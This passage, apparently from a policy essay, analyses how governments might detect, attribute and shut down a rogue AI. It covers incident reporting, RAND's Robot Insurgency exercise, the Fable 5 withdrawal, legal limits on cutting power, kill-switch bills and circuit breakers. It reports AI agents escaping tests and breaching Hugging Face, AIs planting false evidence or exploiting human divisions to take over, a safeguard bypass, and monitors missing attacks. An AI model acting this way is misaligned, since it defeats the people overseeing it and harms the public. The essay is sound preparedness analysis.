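Other dangerous industries report far smaller events. Ortega describes how an American nuclear operator told its regulator in 2024 that a backup containment building had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill. Ortega wants a similar system for AI, in which a developer would explain in writing, before releasing a model, why it doesn't threaten national security, and would then have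 to report any event that weakened that argument.

Ortega's proposal would catch many near misses, but it covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model. Companies usually keep their most capable models internal for some time before release, so such a rule would be most useful if it also covered internal use.

Arnold and Llerena think that most incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, don't need a rapid report, because the developer should be free to concentrate on containing the damage. They would require quick reporting only for a small number of severe cases. But a developer may not know for weeks whether a case is severe, as happened at OpenAI in June. Their other suggestion, that a developer send a notice of a few lines at once and a full report after the incident, seems better for detecting a rogue AI. The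 notice would take little time to write, and officials who received similar notices from three companies might see a pattern that none of the companies could.

Reports also have to reach national governments, which would make most of the decisions about a rogue AI that had spread across several countries. California's reports go to its emergency office and New York's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, go to the Department of Financial Services. California officials may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government but don't have to, according to CounselStack's copy of SB 53. A warning from OpenAI might therefore go from an engineer to the company's managers, then to a state office in Sacramento, and only then to Washington. SB 53 requires little more in the report than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so officials in Washington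 might have to ask the company for more details.

In November 2026 a California state report recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's current law, SB 53, had been in force for less than a year when these proposals appeared, which is quick for legislation but slow compared with the models.

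### How long attribution takes

Investigators took longer to trace some well-known attacks by states than OpenAI took to trace its own agents. The WannaCry attack locked hundreds of thousands of computers on 12 May 2017, including many in British hospitals, and was public knowledge within hours. The US government didn't publicly blame North Korea until December, seven months later. In the SolarWinds case, American agencies said about four weeks after the discovery that the hackers were probably Russian. They formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, four months after the discovery.

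Attribution was faster than the dates of public accusations suggest. The National Security Agency had reportedly linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence by mid-June, about a month after the attack. Governments often delay an accusation until they can defend it in public and have chosen a punishment. A president facing a spreading AI wouldn't need to wait for either, so a few weeks is a fairer estimate for attribution than several months.

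A rogue AI would be harder to identify in some ways. Investigators would need to know which model it was, where it was running and whether anyone had told it to attack. If nobody had, its developer might sincerely deny involvement, as OpenAI could have done on 16 July. The AI might also plant false evidence. Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics left code in their malware that pointed to North Korea, and an AI could do the same to make two governments blame each other.

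AI also speeds up investigations. Hugging Face used it to do days of work in hours. Developers could help most by checking their own records as soon as anyone announces an attack by an unknown AI. OpenAI made the connection in four days, even though it wasn't looking for one. If every major developer had to make this check, finding the source might take a day or two when the AI was still running on its developer's computers.

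Detection could still use up most of the available time. If an AI stayed hidden for as long as the SolarWinds hackers did, and investigators then needed a month to identify it, ten months would have passed. By then, its first converted car plants could be open. The comparison isn't exact, because people would see the plants being converted, though they might not know that a rogue AI was behind it.

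### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has tested how officials might behave when they don't know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

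In the first turn, the participants learn that a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, disrupted much of the country, and hit other countries. Nobody knows who did it. The participants discuss who might be responsible and what the president should do.

The second turn is set one week later. The participants hear that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knows what they want. The participants have to advise the president again and look back at their earlier advice.

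The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected, and the responses they favoured were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

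A government can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for help with a shared emergency. If the president guessed wrong in the first week, the mistake could do more harm than a week of inaction, because it would turn the most useful partner into an enemy. The participants were also more willing to act aggressively when they didn't know whether another attack was coming. A rogue AI might benefit greatly from their fear and uncertainty.

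The participants thought that the United States lacked much of what it would need. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, trace its owner and tell an accident from an attack, but noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Participants in every run asked for a way to counterattack the AI. In one run, they realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to organise a response. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as the one in the scenario.

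These are opinions from short discussions, and RAND's analysts chose which ones to report. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Still, the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and some of the participants had held the jobs they were playing.

RAND wrote the one-week gap into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence about how long attribution would take. The scenario was probably also too easy, because participants received a definite answer at the end of the week. Real officials might get a report that put the chance of a rogue AI at 60 per cent, with one agency dissenting, and would still have to choose between the incompatible responses.

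### What officials could do before they know

Some participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

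These steps would let a government begin the later stages of the response chain before investigators had finished attribution. They would save the most time in a case like WannaCry, where everyone could see the damage at once and the argument was over who had caused it, but they would not help against an AI that nobody had detected.

They would also take effect at different speeds. A utility can't rebuild its defences in a week, so better protection would help only if it were in place before the attack. The same is true of the backup systems that participants wanted for finance, food and healthcare. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI controls enough resources before anyone detects it, which is another reason to do this work early.

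Isolating data centres could be much faster, but officials would first have to do part of the work of attribution by finding out where the AI was running, even if they didn't know who had built it. They could isolate every suspect data centre to be safe, but that would cut off hospitals, banks and perhaps the investigators' own AI tools. The participants had no estimate of what such measures would cost and asked for one.

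## Ordering a shutdown and carrying it out

Once investigators have found a rogue AI, officials have to decide to stop it, and then someone has to shut it down. The decision can be very fast. In June 2026 the American government took about a day to get two of the world's most capable AI models withdrawn everywhere, but it did so by writing to a company that obeyed. The government has far fewer quick options when nobody in charge of an AI is able or willing to turn it off.

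### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a general-use version of Mythos 5, which had strong cybersecurity abilities and was available only to selected users. According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. The order to withdraw both models came three days after the release.

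| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that it has got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies call officials that evening or the next morning. |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
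| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order. |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access. |
| Friday 26 June | The Commerce Department lets a limited group of trusted users have Mythos 5 back. |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions on Fable 5. |

The order was an export control that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it turned the models off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

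The two sides agreed that Amazon had found a way round some of the safeguards, but disagreed about how dangerous this was. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never mentioned this suspicion.

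Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new models. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to it.

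Anthropic's account of this technique looks stronger, since Moussouris broadly supports it and the government had given the company only verbal evidence. But officials had reason to worry about what someone might do with a better technique, and Anthropic itself expects people to find one eventually. The settlement didn't resolve this disagreement, but Anthropic agreed to let the government test new models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such flaws (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

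The government could act this quickly partly because nobody outside the executive branch had to examine its evidence. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent standard for when to use it. A standard would probably prevent some mistaken shutdowns, but it would also give a company grounds to contest an order while the model kept running.

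### How much this resembles stopping a rogue AI

The case is good evidence that the executive branch can decide overnight, without Congress or a court, using a law written for other purposes. It also bears on a common worry, argued in *Can we just pull the plug?* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that it is hard to get companies to turn off their own revenue. Anthropic did refuse for hours while officials were only asking, but once it had a legal order, it complied in less than five hours, even though it thought the order was wrong.

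This case is much weaker evidence about carrying out a shutdown against a rogue AI. Fable 5 was under its developer's control and wasn't resisting, so Anthropic only had to stop serving it. The order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the models, not to stop running them, so in principle the company's American staff could have kept using them.

An order can also fail because the people who receive it refuse to accept it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of OpenAI's board, which fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had clear legal authority, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. If a board could not enforce the dismissal of one person, it might struggle to switch off a model on which the whole company depended. The Fable case suggests that governments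 can enforce their orders more easily, at least with a company that expects to need their goodwill.

### Earlier emergencies

American officials have made equally fast decisions before, but only when they already had the authority. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers realised at about 8:25 a.m. that hijackers had taken an airliner. At about 9:45, Ben Sliney, the Federal Aviation Administration's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft over the country to land. It was his first day in the job, and he did not wait for the White House. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and by shortly after noon no civilian aircraft were still flying over the country.

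Another order that morning never reached the fighter pilots who were supposed to carry it out. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice-President Dick Cheney authorised them to shoot down hijacked airliners. The air defence commanders for the north-east received the authorisation at 10:31 but did not pass it on, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The last hijacked aircraft had already crashed at 10:03. Sliney's order worked much better because the people carrying it out only had to do what they did every day. Controllers were already talking to the pilots, and the pilots knew how to land.

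In the 2008 financial crisis, the need for a new law delayed the US government by weeks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion under an emergency power it had held since the 1930s. The Treasury had no such power to rescue the banks, so it asked Congress for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury had proposed to buy bad loans from the banks, but by then it was reconsidering. It decided to buy shares in the banks instead, and made the first purchases on 28 October.

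A case from 2021 is closer to what officials might have to do about a rogue AI, because it involved software on other people's computers. On 2 March, Microsoft announced that hackers were breaking into email servers and leaving behind tools that let them return. On 9 April, a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete these tools from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. The FBI announced the operation four days later. Some of the wait of more than five weeks before the court order was sensible, since many owners removed the tools themselves in that time.

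| Emergency | Alarm to decision | Decision to action | Where the authority came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of US airspace, 2001 | 80 minutes | 2½ hours | Existing powers |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days | 25 days to the first payments | A new law |
| Hacked email servers, 2021 | 38 days | 4 days at most | A court warrant |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Under a day | Under 5 hours | Existing powers |

These are only four cases, and officials had more time to spare in some than in others. Still, in the fast cases, someone already had the authority to give the order, and the people who received it could carry it out by ordinary means. If a rogue AI were running on rented computers, the government might have neither advantage.

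### Pulling the plug

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, written for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut off a rogue AI's electricity quickly. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who has to act | What could hold it up |
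|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | The developer, or the firm using the AI | Nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the credentials |
| Shut down the model | The developer | The developer doesn't control the computers involved |
| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, and a court order takes time |
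| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Many private companies have to comply, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut it off from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it has computers abroad |

The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. The developer may be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The AI may have compromised the developer's systems, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures could easily occur together, because a hostile AI would have reason to cause all of them.

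The scenario excludes the worst emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. It involves a moderately dangerous AI on computers that people can identify. A medium-sized firm has licensed a leading model, adapted it for commercial cyber operations, and installed it in a data centre where it rents space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch the adapted model off. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins taking payments from them disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

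If the private companies don't act voluntarily, the government would realistically need a court order to get a shutdown. The data centre's landlord can switch off the machines, but without an order it would be cutting off a paying customer at the request of officials who have no clear power to require it. An order would settle the question of authority and probably protect the landlord if the customer sued. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but government lawyers must first identify a defendant, a law that the defendant is breaking and enough evidence of imminent harm. That case would be harder to bring against a firm that sincerely believes its product is working properly.

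Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the AI, backup power, and several kinds of legal and institutional uncertainty.

A dangerous AI would be hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant sites where developers train models. Officials need to know which building they want a utility to disconnect, and they may not be able to identify it from the firm's name on a contract.

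Backup power makes a shutdown harder both technically and administratively. On-site power kept data centres running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department even told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators so that residents could have more of the grid's power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). An order to the utility would not cover a data centre's own generators. Officials would also need to order the operator to turn them off, and an operator willing to obey could simply have switched off the computers.

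It is legally unclear whether anyone may order a shutdown. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. The people who wrote those rules did not expect that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authority over electricity is also divided between federal regulators, who oversee the high-voltage network and wholesale sales, and the states, which regulate most supply to customers. If federal officials called a utility to have a site disconnected, the utility might reasonably ask its state commission what to do.

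When electricity runs short, grid operators already disconnect whole districts within minutes to prevent a wider blackout. A Texas law from 2025 also requires many large new users, such as data centres, to be ready for disconnection in a shortage. This suggests that part of the legal gap would be fairly easy to close, since the equipment exists and lawmakers could add a dangerous AI to the permitted reasons for using it. But they would have to do so before the emergency, and data centres would still have their backup generators.

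The analysis covers only American law and an AI that cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can do so. Their argument is therefore strongest for moderate incidents, and it is not a forecast of how a government would behave in an attempted takeover.

### What a president could do anyway

In a grave enough emergency, a president might act before the courts could rule. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although no statute authorised him to. The companies sued at once but obeyed in the meantime. The Supreme Court did not rule the seizure unlawful until 2 June, eight weeks later, which would be ample time to switch off a data centre. Legal doubt would probably be less of an obstacle to a president giving the order than to the utility,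 the landlord and their lawyers obeying it promptly.

Clear statutory powers would reduce that hesitation, but the existing ones are poorly suited to ordering a shutdown. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency. Since 2015 the secretary has also been able to order measures that protect the grid from a cyberattack, once the president declares an emergency. That power could help if the AI attacked the grid, but it is much less clear that it would help if the AI attacked hospitals. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, though no president has tried to use it on the internet.

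Export controls, which worked quickly against Fable 5, would do little in the Brown scenario because they govern who may receive a technology. An American firm that runs an AI for its own purposes on American computers may not be exporting anything.

### Who decides and who carries it out

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would stop it. This criticism applies only partly to the most detailed proposal in Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

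The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI after a serious incident. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to court, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order. A request that the department didn't answer within five days would count as refused. A company that disobeyed the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

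The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop their models, confirm that they had obeyed a shutdown order, and submit to an audit or inspection. This would make a repeat of the Fable shutdown more orderly, since officials could order a model shut down directly instead of using export law.

The bill would do much less in the Brown scenario. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI and make it available to others, so the medium-sized firm running the rogue AI would probably fall outside it. The developer might be covered, but it has no way to shut down the adapted model. The bill gives officials no power over the landlord, the network companies or the utility. It also excludes events during structured testing. The incident that prompted the bill, the escape of OpenAI's agents, happened during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether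 the bill would cover it.

The power would also apply only after the department had determined that an incident "has occurred". Officials who expected an incident would have to rely on persuasion, which failed with Anthropic on the morning of 12 June.

A commentary in CyberScoop objects to requiring a shutdown switch at all. It argues that as AI agents become part of banking, power grids and water systems, a switch that stops them would build a point of failure into everything that depends on them. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The CyberScoop objection seems to support designing the switch carefully more than doing without one. A government that needs to stop an AI running a water system will try to do so with or without a switch, and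 would do less harm if the water company had a backup ready. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as switching users to an earlier version of the model.

Later proposals have not closed the gap that Colgan and colleagues describe. The California report of November 2026 recommended a power to order emergency shutdowns, which again mainly settles who decides. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI. A White House official has said that agencies finished a framework for reviewing new models by its 1 August deadline, but the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* notes that the government had not published the text. A review before release would not help anyone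 switch off a model afterwards.

### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

One way to speed up the last two stages is to decide in advance, with a circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers and escalating measures suit different kinds of emergency.

People can reset a circuit breaker quickly. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for only 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide whether the fall was serious enough. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow but none is trying to escape control. Breaking the connection ends the problem, much as a pause in trading can end a panic.

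Escalating measures are for an AI that is working against people. Officials authorise each step deliberately, starting with the mildest, and more drastic steps need approval from higher up. They keep each step in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher takes the idea from Cold War plans for managing a nuclear crisis, but here the steps are meant to match the response to the danger, not to send signals to an enemy.

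The responses fall into three classes:

- **Class 0** stays within a single data centre, for example isolating one system.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, such as a cloud provider's computers across a whole region or part of the internet.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity over a wide area, and accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

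Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political resistance, because people already accept them in markets and power stations. Preparing escalating measures is harder, because national security officials must first agree on who may order what. For Class 2, an automatic trigger would usually be a bad idea, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

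The distinction is useful but hard to apply at the start of an incident, when officials may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary. The players in RAND's exercises could not tell in their first week, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to recognise the difference. It may be safer to let small circuit breakers trip in both cases and use the time to find out which it is. A breaker that pauses one company's agents for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false.

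OpenAI has adopted something close to this since the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, undecided staff would have to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without human involvement.

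A circuit breaker still works only if something detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Scribner reports that the monitors caught only eight of the attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them. Researchers had designed these attacks to be difficult, so the monitors may do better in ordinary use. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on the 30-minute rule alone.

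Another design makes stopping the default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working unless their licence was renewed. Officials could then halt an AI by doing nothing, whereas under current law they need someone to act. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that any circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected if it breaks. The chips would need much stronger protection against tampering than today's chips have, and the scheme would work well only if every country with advanced chips adopted it.

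### Why a costly shutdown takes longer to order

The more damage a shutdown would do, the more certain officials will want to be before they order it. Gruetzemacher suggests as a rough rule that a type of response is justified once the AI threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

Suppose that shutting down a region's data centres would cost $10 billion, and that a rogue AI would do $20 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. The shutdown is worth ordering only if officials think it at least 50 per cent likely that the AI is rogue. If hospitals and banks had good backup systems and the shutdown cost only $2 billion, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Investigators might put the chance at 10 per cent on the first afternoon and need another week to raise it to 50. In this example, preparing hospitals and banks would let officials order the shutdown a week sooner, even with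 the same laws and the same investigation.

Withdrawing Fable 5 caused little disruption by comparison, which probably made it easier to order on weak evidence. Axios' *Scoop* reported that developers found automated work frozen halfway through and companies rushed to switch to other models. A British member of parliament said hospitals there had been using Fable 5. But Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models still worked, and nobody had to turn off a computer that was also running a payroll or a hospital's records.

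A larger shutdown would look more like the accident of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1 per cent of the world's total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Although the electricity stayed on, hospitals postponed operations and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to return to normal.

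For Class 2, Gruetzemacher expects that losing power, food and medical supplies could affect billions of people. Leaders would therefore want extremely strong evidence and the highest political approval, but Gruetzemacher concedes that such evidence may be slow to arrive. Officials who wait for it give the AI longer to act, but if they accept weaker evidence, they may black out a country because of a mistake. A president who has just seen the harm from a small false alarm might well wait.

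Stockpiles of food, spare power supplies and plans for keeping the government running would reduce the delay by making a shutdown easier to survive. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected leaders to be willing to order a shutdown. These preparations seem more certain to speed up the decision than to deter the AI, because deterrence depends on the AI's goals and how long it can wait.

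The length of a shutdown matters as much as its size. A 15-minute halt on a stock exchange is easy to authorise because everyone knows when it will end. An official asked to approve a regional blackout would also want to know how long it would last, but investigators probably could not say. If officials restored the power before removing the rogue AI, they might have to shut it off again, so they could not promise in advance to end the blackout within an hour.

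## Political disagreement within and between states

Political disagreement slows whichever side needs others to agree. A president who orders a regional blackout to stop an AI, and can't say when power will return, should expect objections from governors, companies, voters and foreign governments. The same people could object to an AI's plans. Quarrels between five countries would hold back an AI that needs their help to make chips, but if it is already running in all five, they would hold back the people trying to shut it down.

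### Why disagreement might protect people

An AI that needed the world's industry would have to deal with many people who don't take orders from one another. Friedman's critique of a proposed deal between the United States and China, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists those who could obstruct a worldwide agreement, most of whom could also obstruct an AI. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts rule on property, and states influence energy and construction. Abroad, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and bargaining power.

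How much disagreement between governments would hold back an AI depends on whether it needs all of them to cooperate or only one. Suppose five governments each have an even chance of granting an AI's request, and they decide independently. The AI's chance of success is 1 in 32 (about 3 per cent) if it needs all five to agree, but 31 in 32 (about 97 per cent) if it needs only one.

A single government could probably hold up the production of advanced chips, because they depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that nobody can quickly replace. One government usually couldn't stop data centres or robot factories from being built, since a builder who fails in one country can try the next. Governments also wouldn't decide independently, because an arms race gives each of them a reason to waive its rules once a rival has.

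Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, also thinks it would be safer for several countries to have leading AI companies, as he told Lawfare in August 2026. If one country has them all, its government could nationalise them and put one person in control of every advanced AI. Kokotajlo was mostly worried about human rulers, but a rogue AI that had won over such a government would gain the same control. With ten developers in ten countries, it would have to win over or defeat the other developers and their AIs. But there would also be ten places where an AI could go rogue.

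### The conquistadors

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that a small force can win by exploiting other people's disagreements. He was answering the view that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples were three conquests of the early 16th century.

| Conqueror | Starting force | Divisions he exploited | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec Empire | 600 men | Cities that resented Aztec rule or were fighting it, above all Tlaxcala | Two and a half years, from leaving Cuba in 1519 to taking the capital in 1521 |
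| Francisco Pizarro, Inca Empire | 168 men | A civil war between two brothers over the throne | One year, from seizing the emperor in 1532 to taking the capital in 1533 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, ports around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Rivalries between local rulers, such as those around Goa | Eight years, from 1507 to 1515 |

Cortés brought only 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztecs admitted him to their capital, Tenochtitlan, where he took their emperor hostage, but in 1520 they drove him out with heavy losses. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* describes how he returned with new indigenous allies and retook the city after a three-month siege.

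Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, who had an army of some 40,000 nearby and thought he had little to fear. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom for him and executed him anyway. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* recounts that they found allies among his enemies on the way to the capital, Cuzco.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' weapons were better than their opponents', but not by enough to win without skilled diplomacy. The Europeans knew when they could get away with breaking a promise, and local rulers often misjudged them. He concludes that an AI might not need revolutionary weapons or irresistible charm to take over. In his takeover scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

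Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox had killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that in the Americas it helped the conquerors by weakening and dividing the empires. For a while he limited his claim to times of chaos, but he dropped that condition after reading three books on the subject.

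The caveat about disease seems worth keeping for the Americas, but the general argument doesn't depend on disease. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in a one-day battle, after secretly arranging for the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Eight years later, the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Indigenous allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a small force conquered Mexico. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities joined fewer than 1,000 Spaniards in the siege of Tenochtitlan. Many historians therefore see the conquest largely as a war between indigenous states in which the winning side had Spanish help. Spanish writers played down the allies' role because they wanted the credit and the rewards.

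This supports Kokotajlo's point about division, but it also means that an AI would need a large human coalition whose members had their own reasons to fight. Such a coalition takes time to build, and one of its members may reveal the plan.

These examples may also reflect hindsight bias, since people remember the expeditions that worked. Kokotajlo replied that three such conquests by men from one corner of Europe, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But some of their failures were serious. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea.

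The Spanish invaded the Maya lands of Yucatán in 1527 but did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697. The Maya had many small states, none of which could surrender for the rest, whereas the Aztecs and Incas each had an emperor to seize and a capital to capture. A world of independent governments may be similarly hard for an AI to conquer. The Aztec case suggests that division is more dangerous when a powerful government has many enemies who would welcome an outsider's help.

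### Would a disaster unite people?

An obvious attack might end disagreement and deprive an AI of its allies. The attack on Pearl Harbor is the usual precedent. In mid-1941, about four in five Americans told Gallup pollsters that they would vote to stay out of the war with Germany and Italy. In the week after the attack that December, 97 per cent approved of declaring war on Japan.

These were different questions about different enemies, so the change was less sudden than it looks. By autumn 1941, roughly two-thirds of Americans already thought that defeating Germany mattered more than staying out of the war. Still, only one member of Congress voted against war with Japan, and the government soon gained powers it had lacked for two years.

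Americans became more divided by party over the threat of COVID-19 as the pandemic worsened. In mid-March 2020, 59 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the virus was a major threat to the health of the American population. By July, more than 140,000 Americans had died and the figures had risen to 85 and 46 per cent, widening the gap between the parties from 26 points to 39.

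US politicians cooperated at first in response to Covid-19. The Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0, two weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. They agreed to hand out money, but cooperation broke down over measures that required people to give something up, such as closing schools and wearing masks.

An AI disaster could resemble either case. If people saw a machine attack their cities, they might unite as Americans did in 1941. But in 1941 nobody doubted who had attacked, and the response didn't involve switching off things Americans used every day. A cyberattack by an unknown AI would leave people arguing over who was to blame and how many data centres to close. Even without a disaster, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was.

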